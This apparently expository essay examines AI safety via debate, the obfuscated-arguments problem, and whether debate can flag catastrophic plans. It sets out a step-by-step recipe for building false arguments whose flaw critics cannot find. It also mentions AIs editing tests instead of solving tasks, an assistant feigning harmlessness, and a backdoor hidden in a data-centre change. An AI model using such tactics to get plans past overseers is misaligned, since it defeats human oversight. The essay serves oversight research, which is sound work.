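# Obfuscated arguments and the use of AI debate to detect catastrophic plans

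## How AI debate works, and what it means to use it only to flag catastrophes

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check unaided. Two AI systems argue about a claim or a plan in front of a judge, either a human or a weaker AI, who decides which of them is right. Because the debaters compete, each has a reason to expose the other's errors. The hope is that this will help the judge pick the right winner even when the judge could not have assessed the whole matter alone. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It is part of scalable oversight, a field that looks for ways to give AI systems accurate feedback on tasks that are too difficult for people to evaluate on their own.

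### Why people need help judging AI

Developers train AI systems by rewarding good work, so they need a way to tell good work from bad. Sometimes a computer can do this by comparing a number with the known answer or running tests on code, but much valuable work can't be checked this way. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that carries out a research project in quantitative social science. The agent faces many choices with several defensible options, as well as unwritten rules, such as not computing hundreds of subgroup statistics and then building the paper around the most surprising one. An expert who reads only the finished paper may be unable to tell that the agent broke such a rule. Mistakes in the feedback also have effects beyond the task. AI systems in badly configured coding environments have learned to edit the tests instead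 of solving the problem, and some later behaved dishonestly in settings unrelated to code.

Human overseers can miss defects even in small tasks. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to complete short programming tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent wrote code that broke one of the less obvious requirements but passed the on-screen checks. The instructions had warned that those checks covered only basic functionality. Participants fixed 28 of these 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. The seven participants who called themselves advanced programmers did better, fixing 57%. The tasks were single functions in a laboratory, so the results are weak evidence of how a professional reviewer with more time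 would do. But participants readily spotted the faulty code when a failed check and a comment pointed to the problem, as a critic is meant to do in a debate.

At the other extreme, some work is too long for any human to read. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, with the company's model Claude. *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that the proof runs to roughly 17 million lines of code. A program called Lean could check every step mechanically, but no equivalent program exists for most plans that an AI might propose in business, medicine or government.

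A human could ask a second AI to point out flaws in the first one's work. But an alleged flaw may itself be spurious, for reasons too subtle for the human to see, so someone has to rebut the criticism, and the rebuttal may be flawed too. This reasoning led Irving and colleagues to debate, in which the two AIs keep answering each other until the remaining dispute is simple enough for the human to decide.

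### One debate, step by step

Call the debater who defends an answer or plan the proposer, and the one who attacks it the critic. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, illustrate the procedure with a software review. The proposer has written a large pull request, that is, a bundle of changes to an existing program, and claims that the code works. The debate might then go like this:

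1. The critic asserts that a particular function returns the wrong value on a particular input.
2. The proposer traces the function through on that input, one operation after another, and argues that the value is right.
3. The critic picks a single operation in the trace, a call to a software library, and asserts that the library does not behave as the proposer has assumed.
4. The proposer cites the library's documentation.
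5. The critic replies that the documentation describes a different version from the one installed in the production environment.
6. The judge looks up which version is installed.

The last step takes a minute and requires no understanding of the pull request. It also decides the entire debate.

The general form of the procedure is recursive. The proposer splits a claim into smaller subclaims that together support it. In the simplest case, the main claim holds if every subclaim holds. Such an argument is called conjunctive, and it fails if any subclaim is false. The critic chooses the subclaim it considers false, the proposer splits that one, and they repeat this until the chosen subclaim is small enough for the judge to check directly. If each claim splits into ten and the debate lasts six rounds, the full argument has a million subclaims at the lowest level, and the judge checks one of them.

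One part in a million of an argument can tell the judge something about the rest because the rules push a capable critic to attack the weakest point it can find. Whoever loses the chosen branch loses the whole debate, and a debater who abandons one line of attack for another concedes. If the proposer successfully defends even the weakest point, the judge has some reason to trust the parts that weren't examined. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go. Whether an opening move is good depends on an astronomical number of possible continuations, but a single game between two very strong players is decent evidence about it, and an amateur can count the score at the end.

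Debate depends on the critic's ability to find the weak point. The 2018 proposal relies on the claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and presents this as something to test in each setting rather than as a theorem.

The judge's verdict serves as the training signal. The two debaters, usually copies of one model, practise against each other, and reinforcement learning strengthens the behaviour that wins. Researchers differ on what should happen after training. Irving and colleagues thought it would be enough to use the trained system's opening answer without running the debate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, keep the debate running in deployment, without a human, and trust the proposer's output unless the critic points out a flaw. This second approach is closer to a safety filter and more natural if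 the aim is to stop individual dangerous plans.

### What the 2018 theorem shows

Much of the optimism about debate comes from computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies questions by the time and memory needed to answer them. To get a precise result, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an algorithm *H* that runs in polynomial time. Polynomial time, the usual formal proxy for "feasible", means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.

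Working alone, such a judge can answer the questions in the class P. If one AI may hand it a solution to check, it can answer those in NP, where solutions may be hard to find but are easy to verify. Adding a critic who can respond takes it further, and every additional exchange adds a layer:

∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ ∀*x*₃ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃, …) = 1

In words, the proposer can choose an opening statement on question *q*, and then a reply to each answer the critic might give, so that the judge ends up saying yes whatever the critic does. If the number of exchanges can grow polynomially with the length of the question, formulas of this kind capture a class called PSPACE, which contains every yes-or-no question that a computer can settle with a polynomial amount of memory, even if the computation would take exponentially long. According to the theorem, for any question in PSPACE there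 is a polynomial-time judge for whom optimal play by both debaters yields the correct answer.

Counting primes is an example of how such a weak judge can do this. Suppose the proposer states how many primes there are below 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰ numbers) and how many of them are in the lower half of that range. The counts for the two halves must add up to the total, so if the total is false, the count for at least one half is also false, and the critic says which. The proposer then splits that half, and the critic chooses again. After a hundred halvings, a single number remains, and the judge checks whether it is prime. In all, the judge does some addition and subtraction and one primality test.

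Later work has shown that the judge needs to read very little. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues count the bits a judge must inspect in the question and the debate transcript. For a computation made of *s* elementary logic gates, log₂(*s*) + 3 bits are enough, or 23 bits for a million gates. The proposer writes down the output of every gate, and the critic names one gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge then reads the critic's pointer to that gate, the gate's stated output and its two inputs.

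Both results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power. In the prime-counting debate, for example, the critic must in effect be able to count the primes among more than 10²⁹ numbers to know which half contains the false count, though the judge does not have to. Brown-Cohen and colleagues noted in 2023 that the original scheme needs an honest debater who can simulate an exponential number of computational steps. The 2026 paper on prover-estimator debate, which Irving co-wrote, calls the assumption too strong. Irving and colleagues had offered the theorem in 2018 as an analogy and did not expect trainable systems to reach all of PSPACE. The theorem shows that the judge's weakness need not be the bottleneck, but it leaves open whether a critic with realistic resources can find the flaw. A proposer can exploit this with an obfuscated argument, which is a long argument for a false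 conclusion, with a flaw that neither debater can locate even if both know it exists.

### Catastrophes, and two jobs for debate

A catastrophe, in the sense that matters for oversight, is an outcome that is unacceptable even if it happens very rarely and the AI otherwise behaves as wanted. Suppose an AI agent maintains the software of the data centre on which it runs. It makes ten thousand useful changes and one that installs a backdoor, giving it control of every machine in the building. Its average performance is excellent, but that one change is catastrophic. Even a technically simple change can be catastrophic if it takes control away from people at a point where they cannot easily get it back.

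Christiano's *Low stakes alignment* describes the opposite, low-stakes situation, in which no small number of decisions matters much and only average behaviour over a long period counts. If the AI starts to behave badly, its developers collect new examples, retrain it, and accept a modest loss in the meantime. When stakes are high, one or a few decisions can be catastrophic, so retraining may come too late and something has to catch the bad action before it happens.

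This suggests two different uses for debate. The ambitious use is to establish the truth on any question, such as whether a theory is right, which of two drugs works better, or whether a piece of code is entirely correct. The modest use, catastrophe flagging, is to decide only whether a plan or action would be catastrophic. For the pull request above, the ambitious use includes finding out whether some function returns the wrong value on an odd input. A catastrophe flagger must catch the backdoor, but it can let that bug through as long as the bug wouldn't cause a catastrophe.

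The mechanics stay the same. The AI submits a plan, the proposer defends the claim that the plan is safe (meaning only that it would not be catastrophic), the critic attacks that claim, and the verdict determines whether the plan goes ahead. Irving and colleagues observed that an agent that acts in the world would need a debate for each action. They also noted that the critic can warn about a harmful proposal while most of it stays hidden from the judge, which is useful if the proposal is dangerous to read.

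Such a filter can go wrong in two ways:

| | Plan would be catastrophic | Plan is safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Debate approves the plan** | Missed catastrophe (a failure of soundness) | Correct approval |
| **Debate blocks the plan** | Correct block | False alarm (a failure of completeness, if the proposer argued well) |

A debate is sound if false claims do not win, and complete if true claims can win. When the claim is "this plan is safe", soundness keeps dangerous plans from being approved and completeness allows safe plans to be approved. Brown-Cohen and colleagues defined both terms quantitatively in a 2023 paper. A debate has completeness *c* if an honest proposer with a true claim wins with probability at least *c*, whatever the critic does. It has soundness *s* if a proposer with a false claim wins with probability at most *s* against an honest critic, whatever the proposer does. The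 definition requires *c* to be above one half and *s* below it. With *s* = 0.01, a catastrophic plan would have at most a 1% chance of getting past an honest critic.

Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a filter that blocks every plan never misses a catastrophe and one that approves every plan never raises a false alarm. The word "can" in the definition of completeness matters because a safe plan still needs a proposer able to argue for it. Which property a failure violates depends on how the claim is worded. If the proposer had to defend "this plan is dangerous", a missed catastrophe would count as a failure of completeness.

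Obfuscated arguments threaten the use of debate to settle arbitrary questions. Debate could instead be used only to flag catastrophic plans. Ngo suggested in *Why I'm excited about Debate* (2021) that for this task, reasoning need only track the truth well enough to detect catastrophes. Do obfuscated arguments still threaten this narrower use, and if so, would they cause missed catastrophes or false alarms?

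## How an argument can contain a flaw that neither debater can find

The 2018 theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so an honest critic can always find the flaw in a false argument. Researchers knew from the start that real debaters would sometimes fail to find it, but they did not know whether this would happen only with mathematical problems built to be hard or also in ordinary arguments about ordinary subjects. In 2019 and 2020, a team at OpenAI saw it happen in ordinary arguments while testing debate with people playing the AIs.

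### Debates about icebergs

Experts who earn more for answers that look good to a layperson have a reason to give lazy or wrong ones, and an AI trained on a layperson's ratings is in much the same position. Rules that keep human experts honest might therefore work for AIs too. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup* (2020), describe debates between two people who understood a physics problem well. One defended the right answer and stayed honest, while the other defended a wrong answer by whatever means seemed likely to work. A judge who knew less physics had at most ten minutes to read the debate and pick a winner. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time. They were looking for rules that gave honesty a clear and systematic advantage, and a small statistical gain over unaided judges would not have been enough.

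The problems came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics and mislead most people. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water, and the reader must say whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when the ice melts. (It stays the same.) The judges were paid workers recruited online, and at first many of them were not attentive enough. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, December 2020) reports that a screening test fixed this. To pass, a worker had to get all five critical-reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics problem wrong, which selected careful people who still found the physics hard.

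In the earliest debates, the two sides exchanged short messages. These debates were unreliable, even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater ignored awkward questions or pretended to misunderstand them, and kept steering the discussion away from the weak part of the argument. The team responded with a stricter, recursive format, in which both debaters state a few short claims and object to each other's claims before the debate narrows to one disputed claim.

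The stricter format exposed another trick, which was to use a term ambiguously. In a debate about a melting iceberg with air trapped in it, the dishonest debater argued that the iceberg's displacement increases when the air escapes, so the water spills over. The displacement increases only if "the iceberg" means the ice alone, and an increase makes the water spill over only if the term means the ice and air together. When the critic attacked either step, the dishonest debater chose the reading that made that step true.

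Cross-examination stops debaters from changing what their earlier statements meant. The rules save a copy of a debater at the moment the debater makes a statement, and the opponent may later ask that copy what the statement meant. The copy has no information about which part of the argument was attacked afterward, so it cannot choose the convenient meaning. Human debaters cannot be copied as AI systems can, so they approximated the rule by returning to the earlier point and replaying the debate whenever an answer was surprising. Another rule deducted a small part of a debater's score for choosing where the debate should go next. An honest debater who knows where the error is wins those points back, but a dishonest one who is only stalling does not.

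One problem remained after all these repairs. Barnes had run into it early on, while playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. Without friction, the distances had to be equal, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But Bernoulli's principle, which links faster flow to lower pressure and assumes no loss of energy, seemed to show that one pipe squirts farther. Barnes was fairly sure that this second argument contained a flaw but could not say where.

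By December 2020, as far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could build such an argument for every physics question they had been studying. They published examples about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. In each, a wrong answer rests on a branching tree of subclaims, and at the early branch points it is unclear which half of the tree contains the mistake. They knew no way to find the mistake except to check every subclaim, and they had no fix for the problem.

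### The recipe

Arguments like these are obfuscated arguments. The best the honest debater can say about any particular step is that it has a small chance of being false. Barnes and Christiano give a general method for producing them:

1. Start with the answer you have to defend, whether or not it is true.
2. Pick a related subclaim that is probably true if your answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if your answer is wrong.
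3. Check that the subclaim is substantial enough to support your answer if people assume it, and that an honest debater might plausibly have made it.
4. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies your answer. Then do the same for whatever the critic challenges.

The method depends mainly on the 50% probability in step 2. If both debaters knew that the subclaim was false, the critic would attack it. If they knew that it was true, the critic would attack the inference from it to the answer. At 50%, the critic can only guess which to attack, and must guess again each time the steps are repeated. After enough rounds, the proposer is either defending something that happens to be true or has accumulated so many substantial false assumptions that the false answer follows easily from them. The method works on any subject, so the answer in step 1 could be "this plan is safe".

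Formal logic shows exactly where the flaw goes. The statement P ⇒ Q means "if P, then Q", and logicians count it as false only when P is true and Q is false. Suppose the proposer has to defend a false claim F. The proposer picks some statement A that, as far as either debater can tell, has a 50% chance of being true, and offers two subclaims:

- (1) A
- (2) A ⇒ F

Together, (1) and (2) imply F. Since F is false, exactly one of them must be false, which is (1) if A is false and (2) if A is true. The critic knows this but still has to guess which one to attack.

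To defend (1), the proposer picks another even-odds statement, B, and offers:

- (1.1) B ⇒ A
- (1.2) (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A

To defend (2), the proposer does the same with a statement C:

- (2.1) C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)
- (2.2) (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F)

There are now four subclaims at the bottom of the tree, its leaves, and in every case just one of them is false:

| Is A true? | The statement that then matters | The only false leaf |
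|---|---|---|
| No | B is true | (1.1) |
| No | B is false | (1.2) |
| Yes | C is true | (2.1) |
| Yes | C is false | (2.2) |

In the first row, for example, B is true and A is false, so (1.1) is false. Subclaim (1.2) is true because it starts from that false statement. Subclaims (2.1) and (2.2) are also true because both end in A ⇒ F, which is true whenever A is false.

The proposer uses nested implications because defending A with the simpler pair "B" and "B ⇒ A" would give the critic an error to find whenever B was false, even if A was true. In the nested form, a true claim always splits into two true subclaims, and a false claim always splits into one true subclaim and one false one. If the proposer starts from a false claim and repeats the step for *d* levels, the tree has 2^*d* leaves, and exactly one is false. At depth 10 there are 1,024 leaves, and each has a slightly less than 0.1%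 chance of being the false one.

The proposer never has to write out the whole tree, because a ten-round debate takes only ten splits, each with one new statement. The critic has to guess correctly ten times in a row, since a single wrong guess leads into a part of the tree where every claim is true, and the critic loses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, whose prover-estimator debate is a later attempt to avoid the obfuscated arguments problem, define it by this imbalance, in which a dishonest strategy that takes little computation forces the honest opponent to solve an intractable problem to win.

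In the logic example, A can be any statement whose truth is as uncertain as a coin toss, such as that a particular, extremely distant digit of π is even. But no judge would accept "if that digit is even, then the water level rises". In a real debate, the proposer needs uncertain statements that are also relevant to the question, and it is much less obvious that every subject has many of them.

### Factoring and counting

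Cryptography is a well-known source of uncertain and relevant statements. RSA-2048 is a number of about 617 digits, made by multiplying two large primes. Multiplying them is easy, but there is no known practical way for conventional computers to recover the primes from the result, according to Business Standard's *Explained* (2026). Rumours in late 2026 that an AI laboratory had done this came with no public demonstration.

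Barnes and Christiano imagine a debate about whether a given number has any prime factors other than itself. The honest debater runs a primality test, which is quick and can show that a number is composite without revealing its factors. The honest debater then argues in two steps that a certain lemma is true and that the lemma implies the test never wrongly calls a number composite. The dishonest debater picks some number *X* and also argues in two steps, claiming that there is no prime factor below *X* and none above *X*.

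The honest debater can prove that at least one of the dishonest steps is false. But anyone who could reliably tell which one could soon factor RSA-2048 by asking the same question about smaller and smaller ranges. For this to work from the first step, the debaters should split only the range up to the number's square root. The smaller prime lies below the square root and the larger one above it, so splitting the full range would give the critic one correct answer without searching. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) describes a version in which the proposer cuts the range into many intervals at once and declares each of them free of factors. At most two of these declarations are false, and the critic has to check them all.

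The judge's limits do not cause this failure, because the judge could settle the debate with a single division if the critic could name a factor. When someone factored the smaller number RSA-260 in 2026, Scientific American pointed out that readers could confirm the result the same way.

Even so, Barnes and Christiano do not believe that the factoring example would defeat debate in practice, because the two arguments look too different. The proof behind the primality test is fairly short, and finding a mistake in it would be far easier than factoring a 617-digit number. The honest debater can therefore tell the judge that the opponent's failure to find a mistake in the proof is evidence for it, while a failure to find the factors is not evidence that there are none. Judges could learn to reject any argument that depends on a famously hard search. Barnes and Christiano worry more about the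 physics arguments, which give judges no such feature to look for. They also point out that mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years.

Counting is a more ordinary example. In the debate about the primes below 2¹⁰⁰, the critic had to say which half of the range contained the false count. Barnes and colleagues consider debaters who can count exactly only over short intervals and have to estimate over longer ones. Suppose both debaters know the true total, and the proposer overstates it by 1,000. The proposer estimates the count for each half, sees that the estimates add up to about 1,000 less than the claimed total, and adds about 500 to each. If the estimates are uncertain by more than 500, the critic can't tell which half is worse and has to guess. The next split leaves an excess of about 250, and after ten splits the excess is about 1. After twenty, the proposer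 is very probably defending a correct count, provided that the estimates are good for short intervals.

### What the judge sees

A judge could still cope with obfuscated arguments if they looked different from honest ones. Barnes and Christiano looked for a difference by writing out honest arguments for the right answers to similar physics puzzles. One honest tree already had around 30 subclaims when less than half of it was complete. At the leaves, the largest disagreement between the two sides was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. A judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side there, which is probably too much to ask of a layperson. Another honest tree had more than 20 subclaims but had reached a leaf in only one branch, and one step was so weakly supported that the honest debater would probably have lost if the judge had examined it.

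Length and fragility do not distinguish dishonest arguments from honest ones. A mismatch between an argument and how its maker actually formed their beliefs is not a reliable sign of obfuscation either, because honest debaters also depart from their own reasoning when they explain it to a layperson. They have to replace intuitions and shortcuts with explicit steps. In both cases, the judge faces a long argument and two debaters who disagree about whether a flaw is unlikely enough for the argument to be trusted.

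An honest debater could try to start a second debate about whether the opponent's argument is suspicious. But the suspicion may be hard to defend if it rests on having solved many physics problems and feeling that this approach will get messy. Barnes told the podcast host Filan in 2021 that an argument about mechanics might look fishy because an argument from energy would usually be simpler, but that in a debate about quantum physics, Barnes would have no idea what a reasonable strategy looks like. Most judges will usually have the same problem, since debate is meant for subjects they do not understand.

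Spot checks help very little. Take an argument with 1,000 steps, all of which must be true, and suppose that the judge considers it equally likely that the argument is sound and that it contains exactly one false step. The judge checks 20 steps at random. If there is a false step, the chance of hitting it is 20 in 1,000, or 2%. If all 20 steps turn out to be correct, Bayes' rule gives the new probability that the argument is sound:

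0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.98) ≈ 0.505

After 20 clean checks, the judge's confidence that the argument is sound has risen from 50% to about 50.5%. Reaching 95% would take nearly 950 clean checks. If an unsound argument had to contain 100 false steps instead of one, the same 20 checks would raise the judge's confidence to about 89%.

The danger comes from arguments that are both long and fragile. Li and colleagues give an example that separates the two properties. Suppose that a claim counts as true if most of the 99 published papers on the subject are correct and support it. If the proposer says that two thirds of the papers do, the claim can be false only if the proposer is wrong about at least a quarter of them, so a critic who checks a few at random will probably find a bad one. If the proposer says that only 50 papers do, one bad paper overturns the majority, and the critic has to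 check all 50.

Li and colleagues also prove that cleverer rules cannot remove this burden in general. Their result treats human judgement as a black box, so the only way to find out whether a step is right is to ask what a human would say about it. Under this assumption, the number of questions needed to find the flaw grows at least in proportion to ρ^*d*, where *d* is the depth of the tree and ρ measures how sensitive each claim is to errors in its subclaims. For a conjunctive argument, ρ is the number of subclaims at each split, so ρ^*d* is the number of leaves, and the critic can do little better than search the entire tree. The theorem does not apply to a debater who understands the subject well enough to tell which branch is bad without asking such questions.

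### What debaters with limited computing power can establish

If debaters cannot be relied on to find flaws in long arguments, the critic's silence is much weaker evidence that an argument is sound than was hoped in the 2018 proposal. It is good evidence only where a random search would probably have found a flaw if there were one, either because the argument is short enough to check every step or because it fails only if many of its steps are wrong.

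Barnes and Christiano use complexity theory to express the limit. They say that if the debaters run in polynomial time, people can trust only conclusions in a class called MA, short for Merlin and Arthur. Merlin, a wizard with unlimited computing power, gives King Arthur a single written proof, which must be short enough for Arthur to read. Arthur has ordinary computing power and can toss coins, and he decides whether to believe the proof, with a small allowance for error. MA resembles NP, the class of questions whose solutions are easy to verify, except that the verifier may use chance.

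People can trust a conclusion only if the debaters have enough computing power to check the argument for it. This restricts debate to a much smaller class of problems than PSPACE or the even larger NEXP, which debate with cross-examination can reach in theory if the debaters have unlimited computing power. Both classes allow exponentially large arguments.

Debate can still be useful within this limit. If a debater can examine a million steps, debate can support conclusions that rest on a million steps, far more than any human judge could read. But the same computing power would also allow a simpler method, in which both debaters write out their arguments in full and a model trained to imitate a human checker goes through every line. Debate was originally appealing because it seemed to avoid this much computation.

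Experts cannot justify much of what they know in steps that a layperson could check. A physicist may be entitled to 90% confidence in an answer yet be unable to write out such an argument for it in any reasonable time. The physicist's own reasoning is short because it uses concepts the physicist trusts from long experience. Similarly, an AI may have learned concepts that let it solve a problem quickly but don't help it find the error in an argument that takes a different approach.

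Barnes gave Filan the example of an AI that relies on a rule of thumb because the rule worked well throughout its training. In a debate, the AI could defend the rule by stating how well it worked on each half of the training data and inviting the critic to challenge whichever figure is wrong. But an efficient system will not have kept records of how the rule did on each example, so neither debater can tell whether either figure is false. A good rule of thumb therefore ends up with the same kind of support as the claim that RSA-2048 has no factors.

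### How far to trust the evidence

The experiments are weaker evidence than their influence suggests. Barnes told Filan that the team had not "robustly experimentally shown" that people can build obfuscated arguments at will. They had come up with several, reviewed them, and judged that someone could become good at it with practice. They also had not systematically tested whether other experts, seeing the arguments for the first time, could find the mistakes.

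Ngo, who had suggested that debate need only be good enough to detect catastrophes, was not too discouraged by the findings. The physics puzzles are meant to be counterintuitive, and some confuse even people with doctorates in physics. Someone who can solve such a puzzle one way often cannot evaluate a different solution. Confusing transcripts about these puzzles are therefore weak evidence about subjects that both debaters have mastered, and Ngo thought that specialists might learn to refute the misleading arguments after a few weeks of practice. The debaters also had no way to test anything, whereas outside the debate somebody could test the ice cube puzzle by letting an ice cube with a bubble melt in a full glass of water. In Ngo's view, people argued for thousands of years and learned little outside mathematics until they began to check their ideas against empirical predictions.

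The Bernoulli debate supports the first of these doubts, since a specialist in fluid dynamics might well have found the mistake. But whether an argument is obfuscated depends on who is debating. Barnes knew the right answer because perpetual motion is impossible, but did not understand the fluid dynamics well enough to find the mistake. A debater who has mastered school physics can be in the same position with a harder problem. More knowledge lets debaters handle harder problems, but the factoring example suggests that some will always be too hard for debaters with limited computing power. A few physics puzzles are too little evidence to establish how often important questions are that hard.

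Barnes has since come to doubt the recipe, and in a 2025 discussion of prover-estimator debate called it plausible that the recipe fails for arbitrary claims, given fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is structured. The logic example suggests how it could fail. A full tree of depth 10 contains 1,023 separate statements like A, B and C, and the flaw is equally likely to be anywhere only if the debaters regard these statements as independent coin tosses. What people know about a real subject is much more interconnected, so a subclaim strong enough to support a false answer will often conflict with something the critic already knows, which shows the critic where to attack. Barnes also thought that the honest debaters in the experiments may have used poor tactics, and could perhaps have built stronger arguments from several independent lines of evidence.

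A comment published under *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* similarly argues that an obfuscated argument has to spread the probability of error thinly over a great many leaves. This is easy with prime factors, but for other subjects it may often be hard, and perhaps recognisably so. A reply to the comment argues that mild forms of obfuscation are still common. When the task is to find the best option, a debater can present the best one found so far while knowing that more work would turn up a better one. In most such cases, a critic with more time can produce the better option and win. In factoring, the critic makes no such partial progress and has nothing to show the judge until the search finds a prime factor.

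## The view that catastrophes are easier to detect than truth in general

In January 2021, a few weeks after Barnes and Christiano reported that they had no fix for obfuscated arguments, Ngo published a defence of debate. Ngo argues there, in two sentences, that existential safety (avoiding outcomes as bad as human extinction) only requires reasoning that is "truth-conducive enough to detect catastrophes". Ngo expects this to be much easier than finding the truth about all questions, many of which are subtle.

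Detecting catastrophes cannot be harder than answering every question, since it is one part of that task, but it may still be too hard for debate. Overseers need debate to reject a dangerous plan reliably, even when a capable AI argues for it.

### Ngo's case

Ngo starts from the cognitive scientists Dan Sperber and Hugo Mercier's theory that explicit reasoning evolved mainly to help people justify themselves and persuade others. If so, evolution favoured failings such as overconfidence in one's own claims, and these failings do not show that reasoning is a weak tool. People have worked out a good deal of complex science despite them. Ngo infers that debate could also track the truth fairly well, even if the training rewards are somewhat wrong.

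Ngo once thought debate impractical because debates between people are a poor way to find the truth. Human debaters cannot foresee most of the arguments that a debate leaves unexplored, so the outcome is weak evidence about those arguments. Ngo now prefers to imagine a debate in which each side can consult a large team of experts before every statement. In such a debate, a small falsehood is probably a deliberate lie, and it makes sense for the liar to lose. An honest debater will sometimes slip and lose unfairly, but AIs can repeat the debate many times to even out bad luck.

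Repeating the debate helps less against an obfuscated argument, because the critic doesn't know where the flaw is. In the logic example with 1,024 leaves, a critic who guesses anew in each debate has about a 9% chance of finding the false leaf at least once in 100 debates.

A recent experiment supports the more general claim that people can learn from an adversarial exchange. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments. About half of the human judges started with a false belief about the topic, such as that supersonic airliners never existed. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Accuracy did not improve when a single AI adviser argued for one answer, which could be the false one, so having an opposing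 debater seems to have mattered. Results for weaker AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

This result is encouraging for Ngo's claim that adversarial reasoning tends to favor the truth, but it is far too weak for a safety filter, since the human judges still picked the false statement more than 40% of the time. The debaters also had not been trained to win, as they would be in debate training.

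Ngo also thought that the 2020 team had set itself too hard a task. Barnes and Christiano wanted a way to "learn anything that a machine learning model knows". Their method should favour the right answer whenever a model could find it efficiently. Ngo replied that people cannot do this even with one another, because much human knowledge rests on finely honed intuition that others cannot access even when the person who has it cooperates fully. Reliable access to part of what the debaters know would already be useful. For Ngo, the open question was how many of the interesting problems are as hard for debate as breaking cryptographic functions.

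This is a fair answer to anyone who would drop debate because it cannot reach all knowledge. But it helps with catastrophes only if debate can reach the knowledge needed to recognise a dangerous plan. An experienced engineer's sense that a design is unsafe is typical of the knowledge people struggle to put into words, and a safety reviewer would badly want it.

### Large effects and rough estimates

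Ngo argues that harm in particular should be easy to detect because harmful actions have consequences people can check. Two other reasons fit Ngo's view, though the post does not state them: rough estimates may be good enough for very large effects, and a critic needs only one good reason for alarm.

Suppose a plan would cause ten million deaths, and overseers want to block any plan that would cause more than a thousand. They would still block the plan if a debate underestimated the toll by a factor of 1,000. The margin for error is much smaller in ordinary questions. For example, a judge may have to detect a difference of a few percent to decide which of two good drugs works better.

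An obfuscated argument can make the judge miss a harm entirely rather than just underestimate it. If a false step in a safety argument conceals a backdoor, the judge estimates the harm at zero, and a generous margin does not correct that error.

The size of a catastrophe is also a feature of the outcome, and the judge sees only the plan. Anyone can recognise a blackout once it happens, but predicting that a maintenance plan for the grid will cause one is an ordinary hard question about software and electricity. A comment on Christiano's *Learning with Catastrophes* (2016) makes a related point. If overseers judge only by outcomes, and the environment may do anything, no AI can be safe, because some environments produce a disaster whatever the AI does. Overseers therefore have to ask whether the AI's actions would knowably cause something bad. Christiano warned that a powerful AI could take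 catastrophic actions that look inoffensive to a human, and wanted the judge to be a team of humans and AIs more competent than the system it oversees.

How much rough estimates help depends on how bad an outcome must be to count as a catastrophe. Christiano's example of a catastrophe is a self-driving car that speeds up to 65 mph in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, sets a higher threshold. Its *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes a car hitting a pedestrian as undesirable but not catastrophic, and destroying all life on Earth as catastrophic. Fewer plans fall close to the higher threshold, so rough estimates are enough to classify more of them correctly.

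The same document gives the fullest later argument that rough accuracy is enough, though it concerns estimates of an AI's behaviour, not debate. ARC imagines an AI engineering assistant and a catastrophe detector that reports whether a suggested action would cause large-scale harm. Some assistants might only pretend to be harmless while waiting for an opportunity to cause harm. ARC argues that catastrophic actions are so complex that no AI would take one by chance. A deceptive assistant would therefore cause catastrophes at a much higher rate than a benign one, and even imprecise estimates could tell the two apart.

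The premise fits a doomsday device better than it fits the backdoor in the data centre. A few lines of code can open a serious security hole, and careless programmers write such code by accident. For plans like the backdoor, the difference between malice and error may be much smaller than ARC supposes.

ARC would build the detector from a weaker, trusted AI and give it more time to think than the stronger AI. The detector could question the stronger AI about each part of the action and look for inconsistencies, run its own experiments, and flag whatever it did not understand. This is close to a debate with a patient and suspicious judge. But ARC admits that it does not know how to build a detector that has a reasonable chance of catching every catastrophe and still allows the assistant to be useful. If the weaker AI has no chance of recognising some harmful actions, and the stronger AI knows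 which ones, the stronger AI can choose one of them and appear benign.

In remarks that Stein-Perlman quotes, debate researcher Rohin Shah suggests a narrower use, in which developers could train AIs through debate and later have them debate again about especially suspicious actions. This avoids debating every action, but something else must first flag the dangerous ones as suspicious.

### One good reason for alarm

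A proposer who defends a plan has to rule out every route to disaster, while a critic has to show only one. This view assumes that every terrible plan has an explanation of what is terrible about it. Armstrong (2019) defends a similar claim in *Can there be an indescribable hellworld?*. A hellworld is a world of very low value by human standards, though it may look attractive on the surface. Armstrong argues that because human values come from human beings, it is hard to see how a world could violate them in a way that nobody could ever summarise to us. If that is right, trustworthy debate would avoid such worlds.

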